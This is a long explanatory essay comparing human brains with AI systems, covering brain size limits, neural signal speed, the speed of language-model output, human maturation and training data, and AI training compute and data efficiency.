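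Real brains avoid much of this burden by accepting slower signals and having fewer long-distance connections. Species with larger brains have more specialised brain areas, with most connections inside each area. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this as a way of coping with the wiring problem rather than a sign of greater intelligence. It may even have a drawback, since Scientific American describes several studies in which people with shorter or faster connections between brain regions had higher IQs or better working memory. Even with these compromises, white matter takes up a larger share of bigger brains.

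Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons can't get much thinner. Heat sometimes makes one of the channels in a neuron's membrane open by accident. In a thick axon, a single channel has little effect among so many others, but an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

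These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns, but they don't explain why growth stopped where it did. The wiring problem gets worse gradually. If a brain's volume grew by 10 percent, it would be only about 3 percent wider, and a long axon would need about 10 percent more energy to carry signals across it in the same time. That energy would be needed on top of what the new neurons use, but it wouldn't make growth impossible. The limit on axon width prevents brains from packing in smaller neurons, but they could still add more neurons of the same size.

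### Why larger brains paid off for primates

Shulman has tried to explain both why human brains grew and why they stopped. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he argues that a brain is worth more to an animal that lives long enough to use it. If small animals had a 50 percent chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand would survive a 30-month childhood, so hardly any would live to benefit from what they had learned. Large primates live longer and can use their hands to put ideas into practice.

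Human ancestors also had more to learn. Chimpanzees and other primates sometimes invent useful techniques, but they don't actively teach them, so the techniques easily die out. Even people can lose skills this way. Shulman gives the example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. At some point, human ancestors began to gain skills faster than they lost them, and larger brains and greater knowledge could then support each other.

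Patel asked why this process did not continue until everyone was as clever as the cleverest people alive. Shulman replied that the benefits and drawbacks of greater ability seem to have been closely matched, even in recent history. Infectious disease killed a large share of people, so energy used by the immune system could directly save a life. In a famine, someone who needed 20 percent less food was much more likely to survive. Hunters needed strong muscles as well as good planning.

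He adds that harmful mutations appear in every generation and can damage any part of the body. Selection most quickly removes the ones that most reduce survival and reproduction. If weak resistance to malaria killed more people than being slightly less clever, selection would have acted more strongly against mutations that weakened resistance, and many that slightly impaired the brain would have remained. People's brains may therefore work less well than their size would allow.

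Shulman also estimated that doubling the brain's size would add about 30 IQ points. This is a little below the 36 calculated above because he counted a doubling as eight standard deviations instead of ten. He thinks the gain would raise income only modestly, even in a modern society that rewards intelligence well, while the brain would need twice as much energy.

This account fits the evidence better than any barrier does. It explains why growth was so slow, why people with larger brains did not replace everyone else, and why elephants, which have ample energy, did not evolve larger cortexes. But nobody has measured how many more children a forager with a slightly larger brain would have raised, and the figures for IQ and income come from rich modern societies. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman said that his explanations were "still not fully satisfying" without more detailed data.

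### Why has evolution not done it already?

The close balance between costs and benefits makes it harder to argue that a bigger or better brain would be an improvement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask of any proposed enhancement of the human body, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden disadvantage. They describe three kinds of good answer.

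Brain size is one of Bostrom and Sandberg's main examples of a changed trade-off, in which a feature's drawbacks were too great for our ancestors but are now acceptable. Food was scarce for most of human evolution, childbirth was dangerous without surgeons, and a longer childhood meant more years in which a child might die before reproducing. All three drawbacks are now much smaller in rich countries. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy could be beneficial now, even though it would have been harmful in the past. They warn that any particular treatment could still have side effects.

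Value discordance means that people want something different from what selection rewards. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to turning a new BMW into a device for collecting rainwater. A mediocre mechanic could do it, because the car's designers weren't trying to collect rain. Selection favoured brains that helped people raise children in small groups of foragers, and the best brain size for that may not be the best size for proving theorems or designing medicines.

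The third kind of answer is evolutionary restrictions, the limits evolution faced because it lacked tools or materials that engineers have. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, and could not replace a slow axon with a metal wire. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, since evolution has often done with simple materials what engineers still can't do with advanced ones. Even if a computer contains better materials than a brain, someone still has to show that those materials make a better thinker.

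All three answers apply to AI, and together they preserve most of the support that the second premise gives the argument. Biological limits probably stopped brain growth only because a larger brain led to too few extra children to outweigh its disadvantages. The test scores suggest that extra tissue was still adding some ability when growth stopped, so the value of that ability to a forager had probably become small. A developer who wants a machine to do scientific research has no reason to stop at the same point. But the same scores suggest that a somewhat larger brain makes a person only slightly more able, so they give little support to the idea that size alone would make AI far more capable than us.

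## How much faster than neurons can machines think?

If a larger brain adds only a little ability, AI's main advantage over the brain may be speed. Measured speeds are much lower than the ten-million-fold advantage that Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors suggests is possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a leading model released in 2026, writes about twenty times as fast as a skilled typist.

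### Neurons and axons

Most neurons fire far less often than Bostrom's maximum of 200 times a second. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of two spikes a second across 1,854 neurons and small groups of neurons, recorded in people with electrodes in their brains. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* describes some neurons that fire 500 times a second or more and others that fire less than once in ten seconds. These rates reflect how much energy spikes use, and a neuron that is usually silent can still respond quickly. The speed of thought depends more on how long a signal takes to travel between neurons.

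A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse and often much longer to travel along the axon. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues, 2025) estimates signal speeds from the thickness of about 400,000 axons from five donated brains. The median was 3.4 metres a second in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, and 2.7 in shorter connections. Both are about jogging speed. At 2.7 metres a second, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 4 centimetres between the areas for movement and touch. The donors were 60 to 78 years old, so younger brains may be somewhat faster.

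Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they use more energy and take up more room. In axons insulated with myelin, a fatty coating, speed rises in proportion to width, so doubling the speed quadruples the volume. An axon without myelin has to be four times as wide to double its speed, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, so it takes up sixteen times the volume.

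Hari and Parkkonen (2015) point out in *The brain timewise* that thickening every axon would make a large brain catastrophically bigger. Large brains instead have a few very thick axons and many thin ones. Signals between the two halves of the human brain take 3 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the axon. Chip designers make a similar compromise, using thin, slow wires for dense local connections and thick, fast ones for longer distances. But even a chip's slow wires are far faster than axons. *Plenty of Room Above Us* claims that machines can send signals four million times faster than axons, based on the speed of light and an axon speed of 75 metres a second. The typical axon is much slower than that, but signals in wires also travel more slowly than light.

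### The hundred-step rule

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to work out how the brain must compute. If a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, each step in a chain of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds. People can recognise a face or understand a simple sentence in about a second, so the brain must do these tasks in no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, a limit known as the hundred-step rule.

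The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks as the brain, according to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*. The brain needs only a hundred because billions of neurons work at once. Yudkowsky explains that the visual cortex may well perform billions of operations while someone looks at a picture, but not a billion that each depend on the result of the one before.

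Yudkowsky estimates that a single processor from 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² remarks.

The rule applies to quick judgements, not to human thought in general. An hour of concentration allows 360,000 steps, and a mathematician can keep intermediate results on paper. But people work through long chains of reasoning slowly and often make mistakes.

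### Ten bits per second

Behaviour gives another measure of human speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process information at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

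Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister list rates of 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 18 for memorising a pack of cards, and 28 to 45 for reading. By comparison, the senses gather about a billion bits a second.

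Zheng and Meister think much of this difference arises because people can think about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The brain may work this way because it evolved to steer an animal, which can move in only one direction at once. Machines do not have this history, and Zheng and Meister expect that roads will one day suit vehicles that process thousands of bits a second. They advise humans to stay off such roads because they would be too slow for them.

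The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the case for conscious thought "airtight", but objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times. In a later comment, Sauerbrei and a colleague argue that movement accounts for most of the information a person processes, according to Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. Similarly, Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the estimate for the Rubik's cube counts the decision to turn one face, but not the many finger movements needed to turn it. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster stream of inner thought that their behaviour does not reveal.

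Another problem with using this estimate to compare people and machines is that it measures how much information a person's choices contain, which can be very different from how much thinking went into them. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice takes a second or half an hour. A machine that produces a thousand bits a second is not necessarily doing a hundred times as much thinking as a person.

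### The 10,000-fold estimate

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare neurons with transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a computer needs 1,000 switches in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion switches a second, it could do the work of a million successive spikes each second, which would make it 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

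A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes. That time depends directly on the number of switches per spike.

| Switches in sequence per spike | Speed relative to a human | Time for a year of human thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 times | 9 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 times | 4 days |
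| 1,000,000 | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 10,000,000 | the same | 1 year |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 sequential switches a generous estimate, since it would let a spike's strength change a thousand times along its route, with each change depending on the last. The estimate leaves out the work that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many switches that would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in sequence, because biology tends to do things in parallel. Another thousand would only halve the speed advantage, to a factor of 5,000.

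A more important assumption is that every neuron has its own circuits, all working at the same time. At 500 transistors per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 43 trillion transistors, not counting any for the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. Such a machine would fill many chips, but its size would not necessarily slow it down. If a 10-millisecond neural step took one microsecond, light could still travel 300 metres in that time. Connecting all the circuits would be a harder problem. The circuits would also have to change as the machine learned, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a simple version with fixed circuits could not learn.

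The estimate is therefore a reasonable argument that much faster thinking is physically possible, which is all it was meant to show. It does not predict the speed of any particular AI, and today's AI systems have a very different design. They store their parameters in memory and repeatedly fetch them for a much smaller number of arithmetic circuits.

### How fast do current models write?

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so one token a second is about 45 words a minute. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model. The speeds for two faster models come from a ranking in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026). The table's human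 figures come from Zheng and Meister, Xie and Alanwar, and Zimmer.

| Person or model | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Average typist | 51 |
| Skilled typist | 120 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 |
| Adult reading non-fiction | 238 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 2,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 3,500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 10,000 |
| Mercury 2 | about 48,000 |

Claude Opus 5 writes ten times as fast as most people read. Its fast mode runs at about 2.5 times its standard speed, or roughly 50 times as fast as a skilled typist. Mercury 2 is about 400 times as fast as the typist. The fastest models are not the most capable, though. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 highest for intelligence, and Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon highest for speed.

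These speeds are far below 10,000 times human speed, but typing speed overstates how fast people work. Few people could compose a careful technical report at 120 words a minute, even if they could copy one that fast. Models also read much faster than they write. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) explains that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to produce its answer one token at a time.

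### Why larger models answer more slowly

To write each token, a model has to read its parameters from memory. This sets a simple upper limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. If the memory delivers 7,000 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most 7,000 / 140 = 50 tokens a second for one user. A model twice as large could write only 25. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to show why a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 gigabytes, can write only about 19 tokens a second on a phone.

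Faster arithmetic would hardly help, because a chip's arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for data. The chip performs only about two operations for each byte of parameters it reads, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). Over the past two decades, chips' peak arithmetic speed has grown about three times faster than their memory bandwidth.

Developers can raise the limit by splitting a model across several chips that read their shares of the parameters at the same time. But the chips then have to exchange results to finish each token, which adds a delay. Developers can also process many users' requests together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. This greatly increases the system's total output but does not make any single answer arrive sooner.

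Software can also slow down text generation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested several chips generating text for one user at a time. The H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, used only 27 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much less powerful L4 used 81 percent. The H100 finished each small piece of work so quickly that it had to wait for the computer's main processor to send the next one. Engineers can probably remove much of this delay, but moving parameters is harder to avoid.

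Long reasoning reduces the remaining speed advantage. A language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers, often several dozen or more, so it faces something like the hundred-step rule. To reason for longer, it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. If 95 percent of Claude Opus 5's tokens were reasoning, its final answer would arrive at an average of about 120 words a minute, the speed of the skilled typist. The model would take about 40 minutes to produce its maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

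Some models can reason with internal numbers or images instead of putting every step into words. Xie and Alanwar report that on several tasks, such models have beaten models that write out their reasoning. Reasoning this way might recover some of the lost speed, but it would be harder for people to check.

### What does extra speed buy?

Speed is most valuable when each idea depends on the one before. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky notes that Intel could have hired twice as many researchers but did not expect this to double the pace of new chip generations. Researchers who thought twice as fast could speed up such work even where adding more researchers might not.

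Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members would have individually, but Kasparov still won. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence.

Faster thinking helps less when a project also involves waiting. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a task:

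overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that can't be sped up. A team that thinks 20 times faster finishes the thinking in about five months and the whole project in about 17 months, which is about seven times as fast. A team that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about eight hours, but the project still takes a year. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast.

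The gain therefore varies greatly between fields. If experiments took half of the original time, faster thinking could at most double the overall speed. If they took 1 percent, the gain could be as much as a hundredfold. Yudkowsky points to particle physics and astronomy, where researchers often have to wait for accelerators and telescopes, so thinking twice as fast might gain them little. Mathematicians need very little equipment, so they have much more to gain. Yudkowsky also observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that human thinking, rather than equipment, usually limits their progress.

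Amdahl's law treats the experiments as fixed, but a faster thinker might need fewer of them if it learned more from existing data. It could also run experiments at the same time that people would have run one after another. If slow instruments were the bottleneck, there would also be more reason to invest in better ones. Yudkowsky accepts that building new instruments would take time, but suggested in 2013 that some physical problems might be solved by thought alone. If a machine could work out the structures of proteins, he expected molecular nanotechnology, the construction of tiny machines from individual molecules, to follow soon after. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since accurately predicted the structures of a great many proteins, and the nanotechnology has not followed. But Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that was also far better than people at design, so this is not a full test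 of his idea.

Yudkowsky had once expected faster computers to drive AI progress, but by 2013 he thought better algorithms would matter more. The speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had barely increased since 2004. He also thought the first advanced AI might already use a large share of the available computing power and still be slow, which would make it hard to speed up with more hardware. Better algorithms could reduce the number of steps each thought requires. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a modest example of how design can improve speed. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token, so it reads far less from memory than a model of the same size that uses them all.

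## Does AI avoid the decades a human mind takes to mature?

A fast mind still has to learn before it can do skilled work, and people spend decades learning. Developers can train a leading AI model in months by using far more text and computation than a person uses in a lifetime.

### How the human brain matures

The brain keeps changing long after it reaches full size. Synapses multiply quickly in infancy, and then many disappear. *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases* describes a study of 21 brains in which synapse density in part of the frontal cortex peaked at age one or two, about 50 percent above the adult average, then fell until about age 16. Experience helps determine which synapses survive this pruning. In the prefrontal cortex, the reorganisation can continue into the twenties, according to *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal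 Neurons*.

Nerve fibres also gain their coating of myelin, which speeds up signals. *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution* (Miller, Duka and colleagues, 2012) measured the density of coated fibres in the cortex of 24 humans and 20 chimpanzees. Human infants had less than 2 percent of the adult density, while chimpanzee infants had about 20 percent. By adolescence the chimpanzees had reached 96 percent and the humans about 60 percent. Density in humans kept rising until about age 30.

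Brain scans of living people show a similar delay. In *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* (2025), Nishio, Liu and colleagues compared 1,730 people with 33 macaques, using a measure that partly reflects myelin. More than 70 percent of the macaques' cortical regions had stopped changing by age three, which corresponds to about 12 in humans. In humans at age 36, fewer than half of the regions for sensation and movement had stopped changing, and only 20 percent of the regions that combine different kinds of information had done so.

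The layout of the brain's wiring matures at about the same age. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,216 scans and found that the wiring changes in one direction from about age 9 to 32, and then in another until about 66. The network was best arranged for passing signals across the whole brain at about 29. Nobody knows how much the last stages of maturation add to ability, so a 20-year-old may already think like an adult.

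### Why human neurons mature slowly

Synapses take about 5 to 10 years to form in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice (Libé-Philippot, 2025, *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*). Much of this difference comes from inside the cells. When researchers grow neurons from human, chimpanzee and mouse stem cells and transplant them into mouse brains, each kind matures at its own species' pace. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human neurons grow branches more slowly than the chimpanzee ones at first but end up with a more complex shape.

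But human neurons can be made to mature faster. Humans have extra copies of a gene called *SRGAP2*, and these copies appeared as the genus *Homo* was emerging. Libé-Philippot describes an experiment in which researchers reduced the activity of two of the copies in transplanted human neurons. After 18 months, the neurons had as many synapses for their size as those of a child aged 5 to 10. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* reports that briefly blocking certain proteins in the cells that give rise to neurons also made the resulting neurons mature early.

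These experiments suggest that slow maturation is not a fixed limit of living tissue. Faster maturation could have evolved but didn't, perhaps because it has drawbacks. Libé-Philippot notes that one mutation that makes synapses develop too early is a major cause of intellectual disability and autism.

### What a long childhood cost foragers

Forager parents had to feed their children for many years. In a roughly stable population, a woman had about four children, and about half of them survived to reproduce, according to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (Hagen, 2026). Hagen simulated the food that forager families produced and ate over their lives. In the simulation, parents ran short of food in midlife, when they had several dependent children. They could make up the shortage only if older children found some of their own food, mothers stopped having babies, and grandparents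 or other adults helped.

Taking decades to mature was less risky for humans than it would have been for chimpanzees, because humans were more likely to survive each year. *Human uniqueness?* reports that hunter-gatherers have lower death rates than chimpanzees at every age after two.

The usual explanation for such a long childhood is that children needed the time to learn. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) combined records of 714 young foragers from 28 societies. The average five-year-old brought in about 20 percent as much food as a 20-year-old, and the average ten-year-old about half. Children picked fruit as well as adults by adolescence, but kept improving at hunting and digging up tubers into adulthood. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, hunters kill the most game at 39, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence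 Skills?*.

But children also get bigger and stronger as they learn, so these records can't show how much of the improvement comes from learning. *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that people who knew more about the local environment did not bring back more food. Hadza children who had spent time away at boarding school did as well as others on a test of foraging. Some children are also very productive, including a six-year-old Hadza who reportedly gathered 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day. Pretelli and colleagues mention two rival explanations. One is that childhood is long simply because human lives are long, and the other is that children help feed themselves by gathering foods that suit their size.

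In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020) offers a broader version of the learning explanation. She argues that a protected childhood lets people try out many ideas before they have to get results. This could explain why children play so much, even if they aren't learning to hunt. An AI model would also need to explore, but it wouldn't need the 15 years of food that a child needs while exploring.

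### The wait for original work

Modern researchers spend even longer learning than foragers did. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) estimates that the twentieth century's Nobel Prize winners and great inventors typically began contributing actively at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. The age at which they were most likely to make a great advance rose from about 30 to nearly 40, and they did not become more productive later in life to compensate.

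Jones thinks much of the delay comes from the growing amount of knowledge each generation has to learn. The age at which people finished their doctorates also rose over the century, and researchers whose training was interrupted by the world wars had to make up the lost time. If he is right, cumulative culture makes this limit tighter, because every discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before it can contribute.

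### Months instead of decades

AI training runs still take far less time than a childhood, although the research group Epoch AI finds that the runs behind notable models have lengthened by about 20 percent a year since 2010. Emberson and Edelman (2025) argue in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* that it may not be worth training a model for more than nine months.

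A short training run that starts later can achieve more than a long one that starts now, because chips and training methods keep improving. Suppose they improve enough each year to triple what a developer can achieve in a month of training. A two-year run that starts today does 24 months of training at today's rate. A one-year run that starts a year from now finishes on the same day but does the equivalent of 36 months at today's rate. Parents can't make a similar choice, because a child who starts school a year late doesn't get a better brain.

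The final training run is only part of the work, however. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that developers first run many experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. Developers can do much of this while an earlier model is in use, so new models still arrive often. Anthropic released both Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 2026.

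### How much computation is in a lifetime?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would reach that total in about a billion seconds, or roughly thirty years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much.

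The comparison depends heavily on how fast the brain computes. The table uses the range of estimates that Sotala collected and the speed that Davidson and colleagues' figure implies.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP a second) | Computation in 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 10²⁰ | 5 million times as much |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 5,000 times as much |
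| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | half as much |
| 10²⁵ | 10³⁴ | a 20-millionth as much |

The two highest speeds are for a faithful simulation of the whole brain. On the lower estimates, Grok 4 used much more computation than a person does. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 human lifetimes by Davidson and colleagues' figure.

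Developers fit so much computation into a few months by using many chips at once. Even if Grok 4's training had lasted nine months, the chips would have had to average about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, which is 20,000 times the speed of a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A child can't speed up learning this way, because each brain has to learn from its own experience at its own pace.

### Words heard and tokens read

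Models also need far more language than people do. Today's language models learn from about 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and colleagues' estimate.

A child who hears speech for four hours a day at 160 words a minute will have heard about 250 million words, or 340 million tokens, by age 18. A model trained on 100,000 times as much would process 34 trillion tokens, which would take 1.8 million years to hear at the child's pace.

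Counting only words makes the child's task look harder than it is, because children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. If the senses gather a billion bits a second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, a child takes in roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ bits while awake over 18 years, several hundred times the raw data in 34 trillion tokens of text. But most of this sensory data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, and very little of it is about history or chemistry.

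The model also learns much more than any one person knows. A person may become a good doctor after reading a few hundred books on medicine, while a model that reads millions of books learns some medicine, law and Portuguese. The model therefore uses more data partly because it covers more subjects. It is also less efficient with data, since a person can usually learn a new skill from far fewer examples.

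### Does evolution count as training?

Some people think this comparison is unfair because children are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Perhaps we should count that evolution as part of the brain's training, which would make humans look much less efficient.

Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, though. The human genome has about three billion letters, each holding two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes. At two bytes each, the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up more than 4,000 times as much space. The genome has room for a good way of learning and some useful instincts, but not for nearly as many facts as a trained model stores.

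Forethought makes a similar distinction between a learning algorithm and what it has learned. A network trained to play chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, could master Go by the same method. Likewise, the human way of learning evolved among hunters on the savannah but also works for string theory. On this view, evolution is more like the research that goes into designing an AI system than the final training run.

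If we count evolution on the human side, we should therefore count the developers' earlier experiments on the AI side. Denain and Wu's finding suggests that this would more than double the computation behind a typical model. It would still leave out the human brains that wrote the training text, which evolution also produced. This history matters little to how long it takes to produce one more skilled mind, because a child born today still needs decades, while a developer with a working method needs months.

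### Is the brain undertrained?

Davidson and colleagues call the brain "severely undertrained", meaning that it gets too little experience for its size. A 30-year-old has about 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 100,000 for every second of life. By contrast, if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been trained on 34 trillion tokens, it would have had about 21 tokens for every parameter. Davidson and colleagues add that people spend little of their time on focused study and that their lessons could be much better. They argue from these points that AI software could improve a great deal.

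Whether a brain is undertrained for its size depends on which resources are scarce. AI developers balance a model's size against its data to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation. Evolution wasn't constrained by a fixed amount of computation. An extra synapse needed only a little more food, while an extra year of childhood was dangerous, so it could make sense to build a large brain that learned quickly from limited experience. Larger neural networks tend to learn more from each example, so the brain's size may be one reason people need so little data.

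Some ages may also have more room for improvement than others. Evolution has had all of human existence to make infants good at learning to see and move, but only a few centuries to make ten-year-olds good at learning algebra. Better teaching might therefore help a great deal with algebra but hardly at all with walking.

### Will AI always need so much data?

The need for data matters most where data is scarce. Developers can collect trillions of words from the internet, but they can't get many recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations.

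Developers can have a model learn by practice, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task. This takes a lot of computation for what the model learns, because it may take hundreds or thousands of steps before the model gets feedback on whether it succeeded. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

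That is a strong argument against continuing to scale up the same methods, but it doesn't rule out better ones. Forethought argues that AI systems could themselves discover a learning method that needs no more data than people do. The human brain shows that such learning is possible, and a method that worked on many kinds of computer task would probably work on other jobs too. Developers would then need much less data for each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience.

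Whether 300 years of recordings is enough depends on how much AI improves. If a person takes three years to learn a job, the recordings contain about 100 times as much experience as one trainee needs. A model that needed 100 times as much experience as a person could just about learn the job from them, but one that needed 100,000 times as much could not.

The weak point in this argument is that AI systems would have to do excellent research before they had learned to learn efficiently. Forethought acknowledges the problem. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, almost nothing would have been written about it, so the next model might understand it poorly. AI systems could write their own training material, but that would take time and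 computation.

Forethought expects such problems to slow AI progress without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time needed. This estimate is a judgement. Forethought says it is unclear how much language models' data efficiency has improved so far, and is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people's data efficiency. Poor data efficiency seriously limits current AI, but there is no good evidence that the limit is permanent.

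### Learning on the job

People keep learning throughout their working lives, but most AI models stop changing at release, when their developers fix their parameters. A model can still learn within a conversation. If a user explains a company's filing system, the model can follow it for the rest of that conversation, but the explanation won't carry over to the next one unless a program saves notes for the model to read.

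This in-context learning needs much less data than training does, but Forethought considers it far less flexible than human learning, and it doesn't work over such long periods. A new employee can spend a year getting to know an organisation and become better at the job. A model with a file of notes can look up the facts, but it may not develop the same judgement. Forethought thinks models could come closer to human learning if they stored their internal "thoughts" instead of words, which would let them build up new ideas as they worked.

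Developers could also retrain models on the work the models do for businesses, but many businesses don't want to share their data with an AI company that also serves their competitors. AI companies often win these customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought suggests training a separate version for each business, though each version would then learn from only one workplace.

If developers solve these problems, AI could learn new subjects much faster than people, because a lesson learned once can go into every copy of a model. No person can have ten years' experience of a technique invented last month, but a thousand copies of a model, each practising at human speed, could build up ten years of practice between them in less than four days. Developers would still need a way to combine what the copies had learned.

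## How large can AI systems grow, and what limits them instead?

AI escapes the limits of skull size and diet, as stated in the third premise of the argument, but shortages of power, chips and money could limit it instead. Running a thousand copies of a model, for example, takes a lot of chips and electricity.

### Synapses and parameters

The leading AI models whose sizes are public have fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model at the time, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, about 36 times Kimi K3's parameter count.

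This ratio is a poor guide to which is more capable, because synapses and parameters work differently. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the programmer Jacob Cannell estimates that a synapse stores about 5 bits and operates about once every two seconds. Many models use 16 bits for each parameter, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second for each of 100 users can use the same parameter 5,000 times a second. But synapses keep changing as a person learns, while most models' parameters stay fixed after release.

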